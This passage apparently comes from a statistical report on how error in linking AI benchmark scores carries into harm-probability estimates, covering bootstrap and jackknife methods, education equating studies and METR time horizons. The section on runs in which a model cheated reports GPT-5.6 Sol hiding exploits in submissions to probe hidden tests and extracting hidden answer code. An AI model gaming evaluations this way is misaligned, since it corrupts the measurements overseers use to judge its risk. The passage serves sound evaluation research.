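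Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the zero point of Ho and colleagues' scale slipped by 0.2 units in one replicate, and the analyst kept the original line from capability to task length (5.3 doublings per unit). The model's task length would seem to change by about one doubling although nothing real had changed. Refitting the line within the same replicate removes the problem, because the slip then affects both stages equally.

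A bootstrap replicate can also omit a model needed to constrain the scale. The Cyber ECI's scale, for instance, depends on two reference models. If both are among the 24 overlap models, at least one will be missing from 60% of the replicates. The analyst can keep both models in every replicate or tie the scale to a benchmark instead, as Ho and colleagues did.

With 200 bootstrap replicates, random resampling alone typically throws the estimated standard error off by about 5%, and with 2,000 by less than 2%. Adding replicates reduces only this simulation noise, because even 10,000 replicates are all drawn from the same 24 models.

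### What to resample

The analyst can resample other things besides models, and each choice answers a different question.

| Drawn at random | What the spread of results reflects |
|---|---|
| Models | Which models happen to exist and have results on both benchmarks |
| Tasks | Which tasks the benchmarks' creators happened to choose |
| Models and tasks | Both of these together |
| Attempts | Luck when the same model repeats the same task |
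| Whole benchmarks | Which benchmarks went into a joint scale such as the ECI |

Resampling whole benchmarks makes sense only for a joint scale. Even then, the old and new benchmarks have to stay in every replicate, because the link between them can't be estimated if either is missing.

Resampling attempts alone gives the narrowest and least useful intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on AI models that operate computer programs, warns that this dramatically understates the uncertainty because it leaves out differences between tasks and between test environments. It proposes drawing tasks first, then environments, then attempts. Repeated attempts at a task also contain less information than the same number of independent attempts would. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on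 26 AI models and 228 tasks. They found that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

Holding the tasks fixed is common in psychology too. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, computed six reliability measures for 889 datasets, and all six treat the test questions as fixed. Lee points to reanalyses of randomised trials in which treating the questions as a sample added enough uncertainty to change the conclusions.

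Some AI evaluators do resample tasks. For BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's larger study, the creators resampled software repositories and vulnerabilities 10,000 times. *BountyBench* (2025) interprets the resulting interval as the range of success rates to expect if someone rebuilt the benchmark from the same distribution.

In a March post, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each containing 1 to 20 similar tasks. An LLM typically attempts each task eight times. Each bootstrap replicate draws families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve that gives the time horizon. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

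Confidence intervals for time horizons can be much wider near the limit of the task suite. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval spans 3.5 doublings, and its upper end is more than four times the estimate. After enlarging the suite, METR (2026) reported an upper end 2.3 times the estimate. METR needs about 300,000 curve fits to reproduce its whole analysis, mostly to compute these intervals, but only the additional tasks narrowed them.

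METR runs its bootstrap separately for each LLM, which suits its purpose because each time horizon depends only on that LLM's results. For a link, each bootstrap replicate needs to use the same draw of tasks for all models. Suppose choosing different old-benchmark tasks would typically move every overlap model by 0.3 doublings in the same direction. The link, and any model placed with it, would also move by 0.3 doublings. If the analyst drew tasks separately for each of 24 models, these shared movements would look like independent noise, and averaging over the models would shrink them to 0.3/√24 ≈ 0.06 doublings.

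On the new benchmark, by contrast, drawing tasks separately for the overlap models and the model to be placed would exaggerate the error. An easier set of tasks raises the scores of both, so most of the change cancels out when they share a draw.

### Families of models

Few AI models have public task-by-task results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists collections of these results. The Cybench collection covers 8 models and 40 tasks, and a bootstrap replicate of those eight models would contain about five different ones on average. The collection for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, covers 19 models and 1,792 questions. SWE-bench Verified has 134 entries, but each is a combination of a model and the software that lets it use tools, so the same model can appear several times under different names.

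We can put a number on the effect of resemblance between models from one developer. In an invented example, the 24 overlap models come from six families of four, and the deviations of two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.5. For families of m models with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The 24 models therefore provide as much information about the average as about 10 independent models (24/2.5). The standard error at the centre of the data grows by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6, from 0.20 to 0.32 doublings. A bootstrap that draws individual models misses nearly all of this increase, so its 95% interval for the centre of the line would contain the true value only about three times in four.

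The effect further from the centre depends on how much capability varies within each family. Three standard deviations above the average model, the standard error was 0.66 doublings when all models were independent. If every family consisted of four equally capable models, it would also grow by a factor of 1.6, to 1.04. If capability were unrelated to family, it would rise only to 0.70, because each family would include both weak and strong models with the same deviation. Real developers probably fall between these cases, since most have released models over several years but only a few have models near the top.

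The usual remedy is to draw whole families of models. Each replicate then consists of six families drawn with replacement, with all four models included each time their family is drawn. What counts as a family is not always obvious. Two models from one developer may have little in common if they were released several years apart, and a model trained on another company's outputs may resemble that company's models. The analyst can reasonably try more than one grouping and use the one that gives the largest standard error.

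### Replicates without the best models

The upper end of a link often depends on very few models. If three of the 24 reach the top of the range, the chance that a replicate contains none of them is (21/24)^24, or 4%. In another 25% of replicates, only one of the three appears, so the upper end depends on a single model.

Drawing families makes this worse. If all three top models belong to the same family, (5/6)^6 or 33% of the replicates contain none of them. If they belong to three different families, 1.6% do. The same-family case is realistic, since the two highest Cybench scores below 100% among those given earlier both belong to Claude models.

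Without the top models, the analyst can still fit a straight line, though it has to be extended further. But a joint fit of S-shaped curves may have no solution. If every remaining model scores close to zero on the new benchmark, a hard benchmark with a steep slope fits the data about as well as an extremely hard one with a gentle slope. The software then stops without an answer or returns the largest value it allows. With a penalty on extreme values, like the one Ho and colleagues used, it returns a moderate-looking number that mostly reflects the penalty.

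Discarding such replicates makes the upper end of the interval too low, because they are the ones in which the data place no upper limit on the new benchmark's difficulty, and therefore none on the old-scale equivalent. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the replicates at the upper end. If 4% of the replicates have no upper limit, the interval has none either, but discarding them would make its upper end finite.

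The number of failed refits should therefore appear next to the interval, and the failures should count as values beyond its upper end. Another option is to give each model a random positive weight in each replicate instead of drawing it or leaving it out, so that every model keeps some influence and the fit fails less often. There are still only three top models, however, and the weights will not reveal an unusual strength that all three share.

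### Intervals that are too narrow

Even when every refit works, percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples. The sample's spread tends to understate the true spread, and the percentile method does not account for how imprecisely a small sample estimates it. For the mean of independent values from a normal distribution, a 95% percentile interval contains the true mean about 93% of the time with 24 values, 90% with ten and 87% with six, which is close to the case of resampling six families.

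In borderline cases this can change a conclusion. *The Organization of Inference* (2026), which compares ways of organising work by AI models, resampled tasks 2,000 times and obtained a 95% interval from −0.158 to −0.008 for one of its contrasts. The interval excludes zero, but a test that randomly flips the signs of the differences gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The two procedures can disagree because they use different reference distributions, but a result this close to the threshold should not depend on a percentile interval alone.

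A simple correction is to use the bootstrap only for the standard error and take the multiplier from the t distribution, which allows for an uncertain standard deviation. With six families (five degrees of freedom), the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval 31% wider. The correction assumes that the errors are roughly symmetrical, which they may not be near the top of a scale.

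Bias-corrected intervals move the percentile limits when the replicates are skewed or not centred on the original estimate. If the replicates are symmetrical around that estimate, the correction does almost nothing and the interval remains too narrow. The size of the correction must also be estimated, and six families are too few to estimate it well.

The jackknife avoids random drawing altogether. The analyst leaves out one family at a time and refits the link, which takes six refits for six families. If θ₁ to θ_G are the old-scale equivalents with each of the G families left out, and θ̄ is their average, the standard error is

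SE = √[((G − 1)/G) × Σ(θ_g − θ̄)²].

In an invented example, the six results differ from their average by 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 doublings. The squares of these differences add up to 0.12, so the standard error is √(5/6 × 0.12) = 0.32 doublings. For an old-scale equivalent of four hours, the t-based interval runs from 2.3 to 7.0 hours. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, it would run from 2.6 to 6.1 hours.

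The jackknife also shows which families affect the result most. Each refit keeps five of the six families, so the top of the range is rarely lost. But if one developer made all the top models, one refit will lack them, and that refit may determine the standard error or fail. The jackknife also works badly for estimates that jump when the data change slightly, such as the nearest task for which experts gave a probability. It should therefore be applied to the old-scale equivalent before that is rounded to the nearest such task.

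A jackknife measures different sources of error depending on what it leaves out. In *Estimating linking error in PIRLS*, Martin, Mullis and colleagues (2012) studied an international reading test that reused 49 of its 98 questions from 2001 in 2006. They scored the 2001 students with both the original and the re-estimated question difficulties and used a jackknife to find the standard error of the difference for each country. The errors were small and had little effect on which changes between 2001 and 2006 were significant, probably because so many questions were shared. But this jackknife worked on differences between students' scores, with the questions held fixed. Monseur and Berezner left out units of questions instead, so their jackknife measured the effect of the choice of questions.

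A Bayesian hierarchical model includes family resemblance in the link by giving each family its own offset from the line. It assumes that the offsets come from a common bell curve, and estimates the line, the offsets and their spread together. Nguyen and Fithian use the same idea for task families but fit their model by maximum likelihood. A Bayesian version can treat a perfect score as "at or above the top", and it produces a wide distribution where a bootstrap refit would fail.

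It can also use the similarity between models from the same developer. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a new model from an unknown developer has a scatter of 1 doubling around the line. If four of the overlap models come from the new model's developer, their shared offset is partly known, and the scatter falls to 0.77 doublings if the line itself is known exactly. This would help with Mythos Preview, as long as its training did not change how Anthropic's models usually deviate from the line.

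The weak point is the spread of the offsets, because a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from six values runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. The analyst's prior assumption about the spread will therefore strongly influence the result, so the analyst needs to state that assumption and vary it.

### How equating methods perform in small samples

Education researchers have tested linking methods on far more data than AI evaluators have. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 techniques on 1,000 real examinations, each taken by at least 5,000 candidates. They split every examination into two shorter tests with some questions in common and used all the candidates to establish the correct conversion between them. They then applied each technique to samples of only 50 to 2,000 candidates per test and measured how far its conversion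 was from the correct one. They varied the share of common questions and the difference in ability between the two groups of candidates, giving 60 scenarios.

The table shows the best technique's average error, as a percentage of the maximum mark, when a quarter of each test consisted of common questions. The group differences are in standard deviations of the candidates' marks.

| Candidates per test | No difference | Difference of 0.4 SD | Difference of 0.8 SD |
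|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.40 |

With forty times as many candidates, the error fell by a factor of 4.7 when the groups were equally able, but only by a factor of 2.0 when their abilities were far apart. The second case is closer to AI, where the models tested on the old benchmark are usually much weaker than those tested on the new one. Testing more old models would therefore reduce the error less than the usual square-root rule suggests.

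The best technique also depended on the sample. With 100 candidates or fewer, simple methods usually did best. One was the Rasch partial credit model, which doesn't give each question its own slope. Another was odds-transform equating, which uses a single formula to match the zero, the maximum and the average of the two tests. With 500 or more candidates and groups of different ability, models with a slope for every question did better. In samples of 50 and 100, those models sometimes produced very large errors, which Benton and Carroll attributed to fits that probably failed to converge. The formula of Ho and colleagues has a separate slope for each benchmark, so these results are a reason to try a common slope when there are few models.

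The study is only loosely comparable to the AI case. Its smallest samples had 50 candidates per test, about twice the 24 models in the illustration and five times their effective number. The candidates took tests linked by common questions, whereas overlap models take both benchmarks in full. Benton and Carroll also gave the most weight to common scores, while a leading AI model is at the edge of the range. Methods that assume a straight line did worse at particular scores near the ends, and Benton and Carroll recommend calculating the standard error at the scores that matter in practice. They measured the error of the conversion but did not test whether bootstrap intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

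### A sample of what?

A more basic objection to resampling models is that the existing frontier models are not a random sample from a larger population. A handful of companies built them, often in response to one another, and the overlap models may include nearly every model with usable results. If the overlap models are the whole population, the argument goes, there is no sampling error to estimate.

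Nguyen and Fithian avoid the difficulty by treating the tasks as a sample and the AI models as fixed. That works for a time horizon, which describes one particular model. A link uses the overlap models as evidence about a different model, so the choice of overlap models can't be ignored. In the earlier illustration, that choice accounted for almost all of the total error at three standard deviations above the average.

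The objection also applies to tasks. Martin and colleagues point out that PISA's older formula treats the shared questions as a random sample of all possible shared questions, and METR admits that the distribution its tasks are drawn from is not well defined.

It is better to interpret the bootstrap as a test of how sensitive the old-scale equivalent is to which models happen to exist. If the result moves by a whole doubling when one developer's models are missing, it is unreliable whether or not those models were a random sample. Under this interpretation, the jackknife by family is preferable because each refit has a concrete meaning, such as what the link would be if Anthropic had never released a model.

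It also means that a 95% interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time. That guarantee would require the new model to relate to the two benchmarks in the same way as the overlap models do. A developer that starts training its models heavily on tasks like those in the new benchmark could change this relationship, and resampling older models would not reveal the change.

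Analysts can test for such changes by fitting the link to models released before a cutoff date and predicting the old-benchmark results of later ones. If the later results fall outside the interval, the interval is too narrow. This check needs later models that still fail some of the old tasks, so for Cybench it cannot include Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

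## Uncertainty from the choice of linking model

A bootstrap refits the link thousands of times, but always in the same form. If the analyst fits a straight line and the true relationship is curved, every replicate will also be a straight line, so the spread among replicates will not reflect the error from missing the curve. More data would reduce the line's standard error but would not remove this error. In the running illustration, the standard error at three standard deviations above the average model was 0.66 doublings of first-solve time with 24 overlap models, and it would fall to 0.07 with 2,400 independent models.

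Specification uncertainty is the spread of results over defensible choices of linking model, data and scoring rule. Social scientists estimate it with a multiverse analysis, in which, as *Visualizing vastness* explains, they run every reasonable version of an analysis and compare their preferred estimate with the full range. An analyst can do the same for a link. The effects of these choices are easiest to compare in doublings. A cut of 20% is 0.32 doublings, and a factor of 1.5 is 0.58.

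### The shape of the curve

Ho and colleagues checked their S-shaped curve by replacing it with a clipped line, which rises steadily and stops abruptly at 0% and 100%. The two fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the clipped line.

The S-curve and the clipped line can still give very different capability estimates for a strong model. The table below compares them on an invented benchmark with a slope of 4, where the clipped line matches the S-curve in height and steepness at a score of 50%. The last column uses the earlier conversion of 5.3 doublings of task length per unit of capability.

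| Score | Capability above the benchmark's difficulty, S-curve | Same, clipped line | Gap (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 1.15 | 0.49 | 3.5 |

The choice of linking model hardly matters in the middle of the range, but at 95% the gap between models is already more than twice the standard error of the line in the illustration.

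Time horizon estimates also depend on the steepness of the fitted curve. METR estimates time horizons from a curve that relates an LLM's success rate to task length, with a separate slope for each LLM. Suppose an LLM completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then 2/slope doublings longer than one hour. With a slope of 1 this is 4 hours, and with a slope of 0.8 it is 5.7 hours. A flatter curve therefore gives a strong LLM a longer estimated time horizon.

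Until March 2026, a modelling mistake raised METR's time-horizon estimates for strong LLMs and lowered them for weak ones. The fit included regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, which made all the curves slightly too flat. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% time horizons of recent LLMs fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier LLMs changed less.

Occasional failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve, because the formula predicts near-certain success there and a flatter curve fits those failures better. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, METR recoded every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

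METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% time horizon by a factor of 2. Estimates for most other LLMs were less sensitive to the choice of method, since Opus 4.6 was the closest to the limit of the task suite.

One of the alternatives gave all LLMs the same slope, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8. It also made the best predictions for task families left out of the fit, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each LLM adds more noise than useful information.

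Benchmarks in a joint fit can likewise have either two parameters each (difficulty and slope) or only a difficulty. In the earlier invented example, the old benchmark was twice as steep as the new one, and a score of 73% on the new benchmark corresponded to 98% on the old one. If both had a slope of 1, the same 73% would correspond to 88%.

### One skill or several

A link based on a single capability scale assumes that models differ only in overall capability. The Claude models' misfits on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, mentioned earlier, are clear exceptions, and Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for programming and less for images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

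If the new benchmark gives more weight to programming than the old one did, the link will tend to overestimate Claude models' equivalent scores on the old scale.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The simplest had one general ability, while a bifactor model added a separate skill for each benchmark. They tested how well each structure separated right from wrong answers in held-out data, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The general ability alone reached 0.90 and the bifactor model 0.95. They conclude that there is a strong general ability but that a purely one-dimensional model is untenable.

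More flexibility did not always help. The model that allowed the separate skills to correlate matched the observed correlations best, but its result on held-out answers fell to 0.77. An analyst with only 24 overlap models would run into this problem much sooner.

The top of the ranking depended heavily on the choice of statistical model. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the AI models by general ability and adjusted for factors such as size and submitter, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% remained in the top tenth. This matters because estimates of harm usually concern the models at the very top. However, the figures may not apply to the leading commercial models, because the leaderboard consists of openly available models, many of them variants of the same few originals.

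Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These figures partly reflect the wide range of models tested, since a 2019 model and a 2025 model will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Agreement may be weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

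### Regression or equating

Analysts can fit even a straight line to the same points in several ways. Ordinary regression finds the line that best predicts the old-scale position from the new result. It is asymmetric, because predicting the new result from the old-scale position and then inverting that line gives a steeper one. Symmetric equating matches the averages and standard deviations of the two sets of results, so converting a result to the other scale and back returns the original value.

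The differences grow with distance from the average. Suppose the overlap models' positions have a standard deviation of 2 doublings and the R² is 0.75, the value Ho and colleagues found between time horizons and GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. For a model three standard deviations above the average on the new benchmark, regression gives a position 5.2 doublings above the average, equating gives 6.0, and the backwards regression gives 6.9.

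Regression gives the best prediction if the new model resembles a random draw from the same population as the overlap models. In that case, a high score probably partly reflects luck or skills specific to the new benchmark, so we should expect a less extreme position on the old scale. But a leading model is usually newer than the overlap models and was built to outperform them, so regression may pull its estimate too far towards their average. Equating makes no such adjustment, so it places high scorers too high whenever the adjustment is justified. Because either method can be wrong, the analyst should include both.

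### Separate or joint calibration

Calibration means estimating the difficulties and slopes. An analyst can calibrate each benchmark separately and then link the results, or calibrate all the benchmarks jointly. Joint calibration uses more information, but a benchmark that fits the model badly can distort the estimates for the others.

The most direct evidence on this choice comes from PISA. Researchers reanalysed its mathematics results from 2003 to 2012 in 32 ways, combining separate or joint calibration with two methods of estimation, two sets of questions and four samples of countries. For 13 selected countries, the average standard error of a country's result rose from 2.36 points with the official method to 3.73 points when the researchers included the variation between the 32 analyses. In 2003, the official intervals for Germany and Iceland did not overlap, but the wider ones did.

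The choice of questions mattered most, both for the results of single rounds and for trends. Germany's 2003 average was about 503 points with all 158 questions and about 505 with only the 34 that appeared in every round. The choice between separate and joint calibration had little effect. Another reanalysis, which recalculated past PISA results jointly, left the ranking of countries in mathematics almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But a stable ranking doesn't show that a link is accurate, because a link has to give the right positions as well as the right order.

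The method for calculating the standard error can matter as much as the estimate itself. In an earlier paper on PISA reading results from 2006 and 2009, Robitzsch and Lüdtke replaced the official standard error with their own, and the number of countries with a significant change fell from 13 to 5.

Robitzsch (2022), in *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, varied factors such as the form of the model, the treatment of questions that are unusually hard in some countries, and the treatment of missing answers. A list of specifications for AI benchmarks could borrow these factors. The equivalents of the last two would be the treatment of tasks that are unusually hard for one developer's models and of tasks that an evaluator could not run, such as the five Cybench tasks missing from Anthropic's tests.

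### Which benchmarks and tasks to include

The estimated rate of AI progress also depends on which benchmarks are used. Ho and colleagues refitted their model to 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 capability units a year, with 95% of the values between 0.43 and 0.64. At 5.3 doublings of task length per unit, that range is 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year. After one year of progress beyond the old benchmark, the estimated position of the leading models could therefore differ by about 1.1 doublings. Refitting the line from capability to task length for each selection would cancel some of this difference.

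Older data had a larger effect than most random selections. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, the estimated rate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale made very little difference. How the data are grouped also matters, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in the fit without adding information.

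Developers may also train their models for the benchmarks they publicly report, which include Cybench. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from benchmarks they had not. The reported benchmarks gave values 0.12 units higher, or 0.6 doublings, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced similar differences, so this may be chance.

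A few tasks can greatly change a single model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changed the 50% time horizons of most models by only 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, however, METR's estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, or by 0.74 doublings, and an analyst could defend using either estimate. The main cause of the drop was RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a small number of tasks can matter.

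### Runs in which a model cheated

Scoring rules can matter more than any choice of curve. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

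| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates span more than four and a half doublings. The intervals for the first two treatments each exclude the other treatment's estimate, so resampling under one scoring rule would not indicate the result under another. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

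Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks without cheating, counting them as successes assumes that it could, and discarding them assumes that the remaining tasks of similar length are a fair substitute. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no attempts, which explains the very wide interval.

The rule for scoring answers obtained by cheating should be the same for both benchmarks in a link and should match the question the experts answered. SaferAI's experts considered an LLM that could solve certain hacking exercises. Copying an answer from a hidden file does not show that ability, so counting it as a failure seems to fit their question best. However, the choice is less clear for cybersecurity than for most subjects, because breaking out of a test's constraints can itself require hacking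 skill.

### Combining the specifications

Before seeing any results, the analyst lists the defensible specifications and writes down why each one is included. Otherwise the analyst could too easily drop specifications that give an inconvenient answer, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low harm probability. The analyst then fits every specification and calculates its standard error, for example by resampling families of models.

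The total variance is the average variance within the specifications plus the variance between them:

SE(total) = √[average of SE_k² + Σ(θ_k − θ̄)²/(K − 1)],

where θ_k is the old-scale equivalent from specification k, SE_k is its standard error, θ̄ is the average of the estimates and K is the number of specifications. The PISA reanalysis used nearly the same formula, but divided by K instead of K − 1.

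In an invented example, five specifications place a model at 6.8, 7.4, 7.9, 8.3 and 9.1 doublings above one minute. These correspond to first-solve times from just under two hours to just over nine. The average is 7.9 doublings, or about four hours, and the standard deviation is 0.87. If each specification has a standard error of 0.66, as in the earlier illustration, the total is

√(0.66² + 0.87²) = 1.10 doublings.

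With the earlier multiplier of 2.07, the lower end of the 95% interval falls from 1.5 hours to 50 minutes, and the upper end rises from 10 hours to 19 hours. For a particular model, where the analyst also includes the scatter of 1 doubling, the total uncertainty rises from 1.20 to 1.48 doublings.

The five specifications are competing descriptions of the same data, so adding more of them does not bring the average closer to the truth. Dividing the 0.87 by √5, as one would for the average of five independent measurements, would therefore be wrong. If anything, the interval is slightly too narrow, because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread.

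The analyst may also count some error twice, since two specifications may disagree only because of chance features of the 24 models. To check this, the analyst can fit all the specifications to each bootstrap replicate. If the difference between two of them often changes sign from one replicate to the next, much of it is sampling noise, which the within-specification variance already covers.

An average is misleading when the results fall into separate groups. The midpoint between 11.3 and 270 hours, measured in doublings, is 55 hours, but none of the three ways of treating GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gives that value. The analyst should instead report a separate result for each scoring rule and combine only specifications that use the same rule.

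### Weighting

The formula gives each specification equal weight, which is simple but makes the average depend on how finely the analyst divides the options. Adding two near-copies of the lowest specification to the five in the example lowers the average from 7.9 to 7.6 doublings, or from about four hours to a little over three, although the analyst has learned nothing new. *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* recommends checking for redundant alternatives, those that lead to the same data. For a link, it also makes sense to assign weights to each decision first. With three S-shaped curves and one clipped line, the analyst might give each shape half of the weight and then divide the S-shaped half equally among the three curves.

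Weights based on fit look more objective but can be extreme. A common method calculates them from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, the S-curve's AIC was better by 18 points. The standard formula converts this difference into odds of about 9,000 to 1, which would give the clipped line almost no weight in the average, even though its R² was slightly higher. These odds also assume that the scores are independent, which they are not when many come from related models.

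It is safer to base weights on how well each specification predicts held-out data. This can justify giving little weight to a specification that clearly predicts worse, such as the correlated model that Hardy and colleagues tested. For specifications that predict about equally well, equal weights are easier to defend.

### Beyond the overlap

Goodness of fit has a more serious limitation when the new model lies beyond the overlap models. For example, adding 0.1(x² − 1) doublings to the straight line in the illustration gives it a slight bend, where x is the distance from the average overlap model in standard deviations. If the overlap models are spread evenly, they lie between about −1.7 and 1.7, and the bent and straight lines differ by at most 0.2 doublings in that range.

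Individual models scatter around the line by a doubling, so the analyst cannot detect such a small bend with only 24 of them. The analyst would need about 500 independent models before the estimated bend was typically twice its standard error. But at x = 3, where the analyst has to place the new model, the two lines are 0.8 doublings apart. A line that bends downwards by the same amount would fit about as well, and would differ from the straight line by 0.8 doublings in the other direction.

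METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of the curve. When METR compared the methods on held-out task families, several did about equally well but gave different time horizons. One of these was the version with the mistaken penalty, so this test would not have exposed the mistake.

Most of the Cybench scores that Ho and colleagues used were low, so the upper part of the Cybench curve depends largely on the assumed shape. An analyst needs that part of the curve for a model that has saturated the benchmark.

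A better test is to leave out the strongest models in the overlap and predict their positions from the weaker ones. This tests extrapolation, though over a shorter distance than the real task requires. An analyst with no good reason to rule out a bend should include both a curve that flattens and one that steepens.

### The choice of specifications

One objection is that the list of specifications is arbitrary. Another analyst would have chosen different ones and obtained a different spread. The 0.87 in the example is therefore not a standard deviation in the usual sense, because the five specifications are not a random sample from any population.

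The combined interval has no guaranteed coverage because the analyst chooses which specifications to include. But using only one specification is also a choice, and it implicitly sets the variance between specifications to zero. If the analyst publishes the list of specifications, others can add to it and see what changes. Someone with no stake in the result could also draw up the list.

The analyst can avoid weights by reporting the range from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound across all specifications. In the example, this range runs from 43 minutes to almost 24 hours. The PISA reanalysis also reported this kind of range. It is easy to understand, but a single implausible specification can make it much wider, and adding specifications never makes it narrower.

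Comparing many specifications can also miss an error they all share. Time horizons depend on how long tasks take humans, and those times are uncertain. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It later found that a typical estimate could be off by a factor of several, with 80% within a factor of 4 of the true time. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest LLMs.

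METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the results changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The values before correction are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Curve | 50% time horizon before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
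| Standard, with occasional failures on easy tasks | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Same slope for all LLMs | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

All four corrected values lie below the lowest uncorrected one. An analyst who compared only the four curves would have found a moderate spread and missed the error they share. The correction is very uncertain, and METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for leading LLMs. Cybench's first-solve times may have a similar problem, since each comes from a single team. An analyst using them should include at least one specification that allows for errors in the task times.

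## Carrying the error through to the harm probability

Once an analyst has a link and an estimate of its error, they can convert an AI model's position on the old scale into a range of first-solve times. The elicited curve turns that range into a range of harm probabilities, which the experts' uncertainty widens. A short formula combines the linking error and the expert uncertainty for a single probability. A whole risk model needs a simulation, because the same linking error affects many of its factors at once.

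### A formula for one probability

Suppose the elicited curve is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds(p) = a + βx + u.

Here x is the AI model's position on the old scale, measured in doublings of first-solve time, and β is the slope of the elicited curve, meaning the increase in log-odds per doubling. The term u is the experts' error, which has standard deviation τ and includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

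The analyst has only an estimate of x, with a linking error whose standard deviation is σ. An error of one doubling shifts the log-odds by β, so the linking error adds a variance of β²σ². If it is unrelated to the experts' errors,

variance of the log-odds ≈ β²σ² + τ².

If the analyst knew x exactly, only τ² would remain. The width of an interval is proportional to the standard deviation, so

widening factor = √(β²σ² + τ²)/τ = √(1 + β²σ²/τ²).

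For a particular AI model, σ includes the standard error of the line, the specification uncertainty and the scatter, which came to 1.48 doublings in the earlier illustration. The widening factor depends on how large βσ is compared with τ.

| βσ/τ | Widening factor |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.16 |

Because the formula adds squares, a linking error half as large as the experts' uncertainty widens the interval by only 12%. A factor close to 1 can therefore occur even with a poor link, if the experts were unsure enough.

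In an invented example, the estimated probability is 40%, β is 0.5, σ is 1 doubling and τ is 0.5. The 95% interval runs from 20% to 64% without linking error and from 14% to 73% with it. Linking error widens the interval by a factor of 1.41 in log-odds but 1.33 in percentage points, because a given step in log-odds changes a probability less when the probability is closer to 0% or 100%.

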